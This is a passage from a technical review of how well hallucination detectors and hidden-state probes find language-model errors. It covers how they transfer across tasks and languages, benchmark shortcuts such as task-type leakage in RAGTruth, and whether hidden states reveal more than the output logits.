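| Writing code | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Average over 17 datasets | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

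Even with training data from the same dataset, a detector's score varies greatly between tasks. SAPLMA reached 0.93 on tool use but only 0.67 on summaries. No detector got above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models. A summary contains many claims but has only one label, so a single bad sentence can make the whole text count as a hallucination.

Semantic entropy did little better than chance on mathematics, yet SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 there by checking the main answer for contradictions with the same five samples. The samples therefore contained useful information that this version of semantic entropy lost. One possible cause is the weighting, which applies a softmax to the samples' log-likelihoods. If one long solution has a log-likelihood 5 above each of the other four, it gets 97% of the weight, and the entropy can't exceed 0.16 nats however much the others disagree. Farquhar and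 colleagues normalised the log-likelihoods for length first, which makes such gaps much smaller. Another possible cause is that two long solutions rarely entail each other in full, even if they reach the same result.

Results also depend on the model. A semantic entropy probe scored 0.81 on question answering for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B, although the researchers trained it separately for each model.

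On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors had almost the same average AUROC whether they used probabilities (0.665), only text (0.661) or hidden states (0.659). But these averages combine good and bad methods. Among the hidden-state detectors, MIND averaged 0.755 and contrast-consistent search averaged 0.567. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, without using labels.

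Small differences in these tables mean little, because some of the tests were tiny. Every score for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/128, which fits a test with only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers. On that test, self-evaluation scored 0.97 and MIND scored 0.58. No published score is below 0.5, although some weak detectors should fall slightly below it by chance. The researchers may have reversed any detector that scored below 0.5, which a developer couldn't do without labels.

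### A shortcut in pooled tests

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined why detectors do well on RAGTruth. The dataset has 17,790 responses from six models, in which human annotators marked the parts that the supplied text doesn't support. The models had three tasks: answering everyday questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record.

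ReDeEP was the leading detector on this dataset. It measures how much the model's copying heads attend to the supplied text and how strongly its MLPs change the hidden state. It treats low attention and large changes as signs of hallucination. On Llama 2 7B, the version that scores individual tokens had an AUROC of 0.733.

Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule based only on the task, which predicts a hallucination if the task is to describe a business and none otherwise. The rule scored 0.712 because annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

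The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of hallucinated responses it flags and the share of other responses it doesn't flag. Judging by the published precision figures, about 82% of the descriptions, 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries in the test portion contained a hallucination. With equal numbers of the three response types, the rule flags 54% of the hallucinated responses and leaves 88% of the others unflagged, so its AUROC is 0.71.

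Within a single task, the rule gives every response the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The trained detectors also do much worse there than on the pooled test:

| Detector on Llama 2 7B | Answers | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP (token version) | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
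| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

The business records are in JSON format, and a linear probe on the last layer identified those prompts perfectly. Any detector that reads hidden states could therefore use the format as a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that the detectors do. The shortcut may also have raised SAPLMA's score on RAGTruth in *OpenHalDet*, which was 0.78. BEACON's pooled test and the image study had the same weakness.

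### Moving a detector to another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage. With Llama 2 7B, logistic regression scored 0.514, SAPLMA 0.552 and a classifier on sparse autoencoder features 0.485. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD scored 0.686 there, so the hidden states contained some information about errors on SQuAD that the detector trained on RAGTruth didn't capture. The logistic regression trained on SQuAD also failed on RAGTruth, scoring 0.448.

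The result for logistic regression may exaggerate the failure, because its AUROC on SQuAD may have been computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. That method makes AUROC equal to average recall, as with the task-type rule, and the probe's two figures are almost exactly equal both when it was trained on SQuAD (0.686) and when it was moved there (0.51). The moved probe also had an F1 of 0.33 despite a precision and recall of 0.51, which happens when a classifier gives nearly every answer the same label. It may therefore have ranked the answers better than its AUROC of 0.514 suggests, but with a cutoff in the wrong place. This doesn't seem to explain SAPLMA's result. SAPLMA flagged every answer, so an AUROC computed from its decisions would be exactly 0.5, and its 0.552 probably reflects a poor ranking.

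These results also provide little evidence about detecting missing knowledge. In one RAGTruth example, a restaurant's record lists no WiFi, but Llama 2 7B's description mentions free WiFi. The prompt contained the right answer, so the error did not come from a fact missing from the model's training. The annotators labelled claims that the given text did not support, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained on their labels to recognise a birthday the model never learned. Llama 3 70B produced the SQuAD labels differently, by comparing each answer with a reference.

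Dubanowska and colleagues don't rule out transfer. They recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on the training data and with a linear probe, and testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning. They also suggest narrower targets than hallucination in general, such as whether the model has information about a given person or place.

### Across languages

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on last-token hidden states in one language and tested them in others. One of their datasets pairs false-premise questions ("When did Google release ChatGPT?") with corrected versions ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?") in eight languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer and Lao. They also used questions about invented names, as well as sets of true and false statements.

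Transfer between languages was worst in the early layers and best around the middle or slightly later. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained in English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer. Probes trained in Khmer did about as well in other languages as in Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the features that work in Khmer also exist in the hidden states for English, but not the other way round.

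Part of the gap arises because questions in different languages occupy different regions of the hidden-state space. The researchers corrected for this by measuring the difference $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ between the average hidden states of the two languages and adding it to every hidden state in the new language. This "mean shifting" raised accuracy substantially. For a linear probe, the effect is easy to work out:

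$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu})+b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)+\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

The last term is the same for every question, so the shift has the same effect as moving the cutoff and can't change how the probe ranks the questions. Suppose English hidden states average (4, 2), Khmer ones average (1, 2), and the probe flags any question whose first number is below 4. It will flag almost every Khmer question until we add (3, 0) to each Khmer hidden state. Since mean shifting recovered much of the lost accuracy, the English probe must already have ranked questions in other languages fairly well.

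A stronger correction, linear projection, can also change the ranking. It finds the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that best maps the hidden states of questions in the new language, $\mathbf{X}_{\text{new}}$, onto those of the same questions in the probe's language, $\mathbf{X}_{\text{probe}}$:

$$\mathbf{W} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}} \lVert \mathbf{X}_{\text{probe}} - \mathbf{X}_{\text{new}}\mathbf{W} \rVert^2$$

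This nearly closed the gap between probes trained in another language and probes trained in the tested one. On Qwen2.5 14B, the best result for Thai (88.3%) came from a probe trained in Chinese, and the best for Khmer (88.2%) from one trained in Malay. The method needs translated questions but no labels in the new language. However, the labels mark whether a question has a false premise, which is the same for every model, so they don't record which facts each model failed to recall.

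Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested factual recall by asking two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For example, the 70B Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but answered wrongly in the other three languages. A small neural network used the final layer at the first token of the answer to predict whether the answer was right.

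When Datta and colleagues trained this detector separately in each language, its performance fell less than the models' own accuracy. On questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu, while the detector's AUROC fell from 0.79 to about 0.70. This comparison slightly understates the detector's decline. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the fall to 0.70 removes almost a third of the detector's advantage over guessing. On multiple-choice science questions, its AUROC fell further, from 0.80 in English to about 0.66 in Bengali.

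Training only in English made a much larger difference. These are the average AUROCs on capitals for a version of the detector that reads the final layer's attention signals. The English-only column is calculated from published percentages.

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English only | Trained in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
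| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the English detector did barely better than guessing. A misplaced cutoff can't explain this, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference from the earlier study, since Xiao and colleagues found that transfer between languages gets worse again in the final layers. The labels also differ, since a false premise has the same meaning in every language, while a model may know a capital in English but not in Urdu.

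The labels in this study are also noisier outside English. The researchers translated the questions and answers automatically, and native or intermediate speakers judged about 90% of a sample of the translations correct. A response counted as right if it contained the reference answer. This rule agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. Some of the lower scores may therefore come from bad labels.

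### Across kinds of missing information

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question detects other kinds. They used six open models and three kinds of question, with two datasets for each kind. The questions were maths problems that leave out a necessary number, reading comprehension questions whose answer isn't in the passage, and questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?".

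A logistic regression at the prompt's last token separated answerable from unanswerable questions very well within each dataset, with average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 for the six models. The researchers then moved the probes without changing them:

| Training and test data | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|
| Between the two mathematics datasets | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Between the two reading datasets | 0.77 to 0.90 |
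| Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Between mathematics and MuSiQue (reading) | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| From questions nobody can answer (SelfAware) to SUM (mathematics) | 0.46 to 0.57 |

The probes transferred reliably between datasets with the same kind of missing information. Transfer between mathematics and reading depended heavily on the model and layer. With a different layer, chosen using only four of the datasets, scores between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. A score of 0.17 means the probe's ranking was strongly reversed, so acting on it would be worse than ignoring it.

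The SelfAware probes may have failed on mathematics because models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the question is incomplete", or because of how the questions are worded. Kamiński and colleagues leave this open. Both datasets that include questions nobody can answer take their answerable questions from ordinary factual quizzes and their unanswerable ones from a different source. A classifier that sees only which words appear scored 0.94 on each dataset, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that word use could predict, the SelfAware probes' AUROC on SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. Some of these probes had apparently learned the style of the questions, which did not help on mathematics.

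The same concern applies to the commit-abstain classifier's result on SelfAware, because the classifier was trained partly on KUQ, the other dataset of questions nobody can answer.

### Over several turns

A user may supply the necessary information over several messages. For example, they might ask what a group's tickets will cost, then give the price per ticket in the next message and the number of people in the one after. A detector should treat the request as incomplete until the user has given both.

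Kamiński and colleagues built 423 such conversations about school maths, short programs and written descriptions, with 1,661 labelled points at which the model had to judge whether it had enough information. They tested four of the models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The single-question probes normally worked best at the middle and late layers, but there they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations in three of the four models. They usually classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early. In the first layer or two, they reached 0.77 to 0.85, but partly by detecting surface features of the text.

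Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.925 to 0.935, while a classifier that saw only the words in the user's messages scored 0.91. Later turns are more likely to be complete, which can raise both scores. Among points at the same turn number, these probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the word-based classifier 0.79. The hidden states contain the information needed to tell when a request is complete, but the experiment gives no evidence that they add anything beyond the users' words.

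### Why the results differ

Some detectors appear not to transfer only because their cutoff is wrong for the new task. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on all but one type of question and chose a cutoff from that training data. For two models, Qwen and Granite, the cutoff flagged 94–99% of the mathematics questions and none of those from SQuAD 2.0. Yet within each dataset, the probes ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight tests. Moving a cutoff requires far fewer labels than training a new probe, so a study that reports only accuracy can make a detector look less reusable than it is. A misplaced cutoff can't explain cases where the AUROC falls to chance, as it did for the English detector on Urdu.

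Similarity between tasks explains much of the remaining variation. Probes transferred well between two sets of incomplete maths problems and between two sets of passages that lacked the answer. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred mostly between tasks that need the same skill. These results suggest that a probe often learns a signal specific to one kind of difficulty.

Similar tasks can define errors differently. RAGTruth and SQuAD both include questions about supplied passages, but RAGTruth's annotators looked for any unsupported detail, while SQuAD's labels depend on whether the answer matches a reference. A response can give the right answer but add an unsupported detail, or repeat the passage faithfully but fail to answer the question. A probe trained on one dataset's labels may therefore be of little use for predicting the other's.

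Broader training data often helps, although the evidence is less clear than it looks. The detector trained in all five languages did almost as well as those trained in each language separately, which shows that one detector can cover several languages. But the test included only those five languages, so we don't know whether it would work in a sixth. The entity probes are better evidence, because Obeso and colleagues trained them on varied long answers and they still worked on mathematics. Broader data can also give a detector more shortcuts. In RAGTruth, pooling three tasks let a detector score well by recognising the task.

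### Detectors that need no training

Nine of the 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* need no training. They include stated confidence, self-evaluation, perplexity, SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore. The other seven are trained or fitted in some way, and all of them use hidden states. These are the best of each group by average AUROC over the 17 datasets, some of them calculated from the published scores:

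| Model | Best without training | Best with training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, 0.73 | SAPLMA, 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore version), 0.69 | MIND, 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | Self-evaluation, 0.72 | SAPLMA, 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | Self-evaluation, 0.71 | MIND, 0.76 |

Training added four to six points, but only when the labelled examples came from the dataset being tested. Datta and colleagues similarly found that their trained classifiers beat semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in every language when the training data included the test language.

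The trained detectors can lose more than that margin when used outside the setting they were trained on. The detector for capitals, when trained only on English data, lost 12 to 18 points in the four other languages. An untrained detector is therefore usually the safer choice for a new task without labels, which fits Orgad and colleagues' results.

Methods that avoid training can still depend on the dataset. ReDeEP doesn't train a classifier on hidden states, but its settings need tuning. On Dolly, another dataset of responses based on supplied text, it scored 0.622 for Llama 3 8B with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Semantic entropy also needs a threshold for how similar two answers must be to count as having the same meaning, which Datta and colleagues set with the help of native speakers.

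Without labels for the new task, a developer also can't tell which untrained detector suits it. On Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity scored 0.79 on multilingual reading questions but only 0.51 on science problems, where the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74.

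## Do hidden states tell more than the output?

A probe needs labelled examples and access to hidden states, so it is worth building only if it reveals something the output doesn't. Orgad and colleagues argue that it does in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Others reply that the advantage mostly disappears when researchers use the output's logits as well as its words. In *OpenHalDet*, detectors that read hidden states and detectors that read only the output had nearly equal average scores on Llama 3.2 3B, so average scores don't settle the question.

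The final hidden state contains at least as much information as the logits, because the model computes the logits from it. Researchers disagree about how much more a simple probe can extract, and whether the extra information concerns the truth of the answer.

### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the claim a precise form. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers to a question above wrong ones. For a question $q$, a scoring method $S$, a set $A$ of right answers and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones,

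$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,b)]$$

$K$ is an AUROC within a single question, except that ties get no credit. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a significantly higher average $K$ than any score based on its token probabilities.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if the model never produced it. It then compared three output scores with a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with that correct answer and one wrong answer. Training on these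 pairs makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising questions the model can't answer.

In one example, they asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
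| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability, normalised for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the hidden state | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but its scores were low. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected both right answers.

The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

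The practical gain was much smaller. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, which a real system can't guarantee. A live detector also has to judge a single answer instead of ranking many answers to the same question.

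### A misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for where a model loses information between its hidden states and its answer. For each of 600 sets of logical premises, they asked a model whether a conclusion followed, once with the true conclusion and once with a false version that differed by a single edit, such as a negation. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

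If the model must choose between the two words, its answer depends on one number, the logit margin:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES whenever the margin $m$ is above zero. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES to every question, and its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Using it as a score, without any training, gave an AUROC of 0.887. A linear probe reached 0.964 on forms of argument absent from its training data.

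Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1. The model answers YES when the margin is above 0, so it answers YES to all four and gets two right. Raising the threshold to 3 makes all four answers right without changing the margins. Villuri and colleagues fitted one threshold to the real margins from 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until each form had been held out once. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

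Prompting can have a similar effect. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin moved to almost exactly zero and accuracy rose to 81.4%, while the order of the margins stayed largely the same. A fitted threshold is less reliable when the prompt changes. On reworded prompts, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on how far the new wording shifted the margins.

The larger models had less to gain:

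| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written replies were less accurate than the 4B model's, mainly because 113 of the 8B model's replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using the 8B model's margin instead avoids this problem.

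Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That fits the larger models well, but for the smallest one, the probe's remaining advantage is bigger than the AUROCs suggest. The margin misorders about 11% of pairs, and the probe under 4%. With a fitted threshold, the margin is right 81% of the time and the probe 90%. At 8B, the difference in AUROC is barely distinguishable from zero.

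Some of the probe's success doesn't depend on logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the 0.6B model's input, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a probe on the full input. Many false conclusions must therefore have seemed implausible on their own. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion contained the same words with the roles swapped, where the AUROC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them.

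### Three diagnoses and a maze

Comparing the margin with the probe shows why a model's answers are uninformative:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Unread direction | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
| Nothing computed | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that reads the same hidden states in a simple way |

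An unread direction is one that the output doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the margin depends only on the first. If the second is high for valid conclusions and low for invalid ones, a probe can separate valid from invalid conclusions even when the margin can't. If a linear probe finds nothing, "nothing computed" is only a provisional diagnosis, because the probe would miss information stored in a more complicated form.

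A margin can also be reversed. When Villuri and colleagues told the models to reply with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one arrangement. The model had separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them, an error that changing the threshold cannot correct.

To check that the probe doesn't find a signal where none exists, the researchers built a maze task. An ant follows moves such as "3 units left, 2 units up", and the model judges whether a stated endpoint is correct. Each false endpoint is the true endpoint of another path, so the endpoint alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and a probe given only the endpoint scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time.

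With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. With two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704, a gap of 0.118. This gap is larger than any in the logic task, and it appeared where surface clues could not help. Villuri and colleagues present it as a sign that their test can detect a partial computation. It is also evidence against the view that the logits contain nearly all the information, at least for a small model that has only partly solved a problem.

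A bad threshold cannot explain the 40% gap on factual questions either, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers. The best output score in that study, P(True), was already a kind of logit margin. Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the logits for "A" (correct) and "B" (incorrect), so it ranks answers exactly as the difference between those logits does. They therefore found a gap between a probe and a margin, and it seems to be much larger than the gap on logic. The choice of letters may have contributed, since arbitrary letters can badly distort a margin. But recalling a record label is also a different task from checking an argument, and the gap may really be larger for recall.

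### Answers with visible faults

Most studies of probes let the model write its answer freely, so a detector can use more than one word. Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write the logical conclusion themselves, with two frontier models grading the results. They then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

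For the 4B model, the ten visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not help. These models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the error was usually visible in the answer. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also beat every probe on the transfer test.

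The researchers conclude only that this kind of test can't show that the hidden states contain useful information, not that they contain none. The result probably applies less to short factual answers. A wrong birth year has the same length and format as a right one, so a classifier based on those features would be of little use. The tasks are also all synthetic and in English, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters.

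### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

The evidence for probes would be better if hidden states revealed a coming error before any sign of it appeared in the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token.

The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be correct. Surface features (the average and lowest log-probability of those tokens) scored 0.515. A classifier that counted words and short runs of letters in the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641.

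The hidden states clearly contained more information than the token probabilities. It is less clear that they contained more than the text. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770. A detector that counts words uses only some of the information in a text, so beating it doesn't show that the text lacks the information found in the hidden states.

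Question difficulty explains much of the hidden states' remaining advantage. On 1,164 harder questions, Kirin combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof. This baseline scored 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score to 0.734, but the gain of 0.053 was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, because one of the six facts was which option is correct, and a live detector wouldn't have that information.

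Difficulty can't explain differences between two attempts at the same question. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline and 75% for the word-count classifier. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came sooner, and the probe did well only on those pairs. On the rest, it scored the right answer higher 52% of the time. Kirin says this is consistent with the model reaching wrong answers quickly, which is also visible in the text.

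The comparison within questions was inconclusive on school maths and on a second version of the model. The probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement, length and token probabilities of four complete attempts. The probe's advantage is that it can give its score early, although a text classifier can also do that.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A probe must do more than beat chance or token probabilities alone to show that hidden states add information beyond the output. A convincing comparison must also account for the text of the answer, the difficulty of the question, the logit margin and the quality of the labels.

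The text may contain the answer earlier than researchers expect. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper described a probe's predictions as strictly pre-answer. The probe read everything up to a line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit found that the correct conclusion appeared before that line in 56% of the attempts in one set, so the probe could have been checking an answer already in the text instead of predicting one.

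In the *Inside-Out* study of factual questions, the correct answers used to train the probe matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at the high temperature of 2. When the researchers added a missing correct answer to the test, it also used the dataset's wording. The probe may therefore have partly learned to prefer names in their standard form. Training a text classifier on the same answers would show how much this matters.

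*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's successes better than Llama did, after both were fine-tuned to predict from exam questions and responses which responses were right. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies a similar control to probes, comparing a probe on the model's own hidden states with text embeddings and with probes on other models.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines that had no access to the hidden states. They used the question's words, its subject, the annotator's estimate of its difficulty, and simple features such as length. On his own factual questions, the hidden states raised the accuracy of predictions about Qwen3 1.7B by at most 3 points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two public trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The Llama result is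 good evidence that hidden states can contain information about factual recall that the question's wording doesn't. It doesn't show that they contain more than the output, because none of the baselines used logits or token probabilities.

Hidden states contain a great deal of information about what the model is about to write. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%. If a model is usually right, a probe trained to predict the right option could therefore do well largely by predicting the model's choice, which the logits already show.

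Bad labels can make either the hidden states or the output text look more informative. Kirin found that 60.6% of the model's maths answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct, so many of the original labels had recorded whether the model finished within the limit. In the logic study, labelling each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last changed only 77 of 1,745 labels, but DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. The test had so few wrong answers that a small change in labels could reverse the conclusion about whether the text was enough.

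On factual recall, *Inside-Out* comes closest to meeting all these conditions. It compares answers to the same question, which removes differences in question difficulty, and its best output score is a logit margin. The researchers also checked the automatic labels against 1,080 answers labelled by hand. The study lacks one control, a classifier that uses only the text of the answers.

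## Does the signal measure ignorance or something else?

A detector can score well by measuring something that only tends to accompany ignorance. Models know less about obscure people than about famous ones, so a rule that flags questions about people with few Wikipedia page views will catch many errors. But the rule measures fame, so it can't catch a wrong answer about a celebrity. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested page views as a detector on Llama 3 8B and got an AUROC of 0.87 on one kind of error and 0.48 on another. They argue that probes have a similar weakness, because hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true.

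### Familiar but wrong associations

Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination by where the answer comes from. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer has no particular connection to the subject. For example, a model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". An associated hallucination comes from a real connection that doesn't answer the question. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. People make this mistake too, including the researchers, who give as an example of a correct answer that Obama studied in Chicago, when he taught there and studied elsewhere.

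Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the original distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

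The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ if they have no tokens in common. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

The researchers then disturbed the model's computation at three points: the hidden states of the name, the attention from the last token to the name, and the hidden state of the last token. At each point, the disturbance affected correct answers and associated errors to a similar degree, and unassociated errors much less. The researchers acknowledge that the attention result follows from how they sorted the errors, and treat the other two as independent evidence. At layer 25, the last-token hidden states for correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with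 one another (1 means the same direction), as did those for associated errors. For unassociated errors, the average was about 0.5. When the model has little information about the person, its hidden states stay close to a common pattern, which a probe can learn to recognise.

These are the AUROCs for Llama, with correct answers as the comparison in both columns:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
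|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A single overall score would hide this weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector with the last-token probe's AUROC of 0.69 on those and 0.93 on unassociated errors would have an overall AUROC of 0.89 (0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93). The weakness matters more for famous people. Among the least viewed people, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most viewed, the figures were 14% and 34%, so almost a third of the errors were associated.

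Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but 28% of those that had led to associated errors, almost the same as the rate for those it had answered correctly (29.5%).

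The sorting procedure probably exaggerates how similar associated errors and correct answers are. Blocking the name tends to change the output most when the model had put most of its probability on one answer, so the procedure tends to label confident errors as associated. This would help explain why the answer's probability can't separate them from correct answers. The last-token probe's 0.69 is still clearly better than chance, so the model's hidden states do contain some information about whether a recalled answer is right. The probes also read the prompt before the model had written an answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that the answer's tokens were the most informative.

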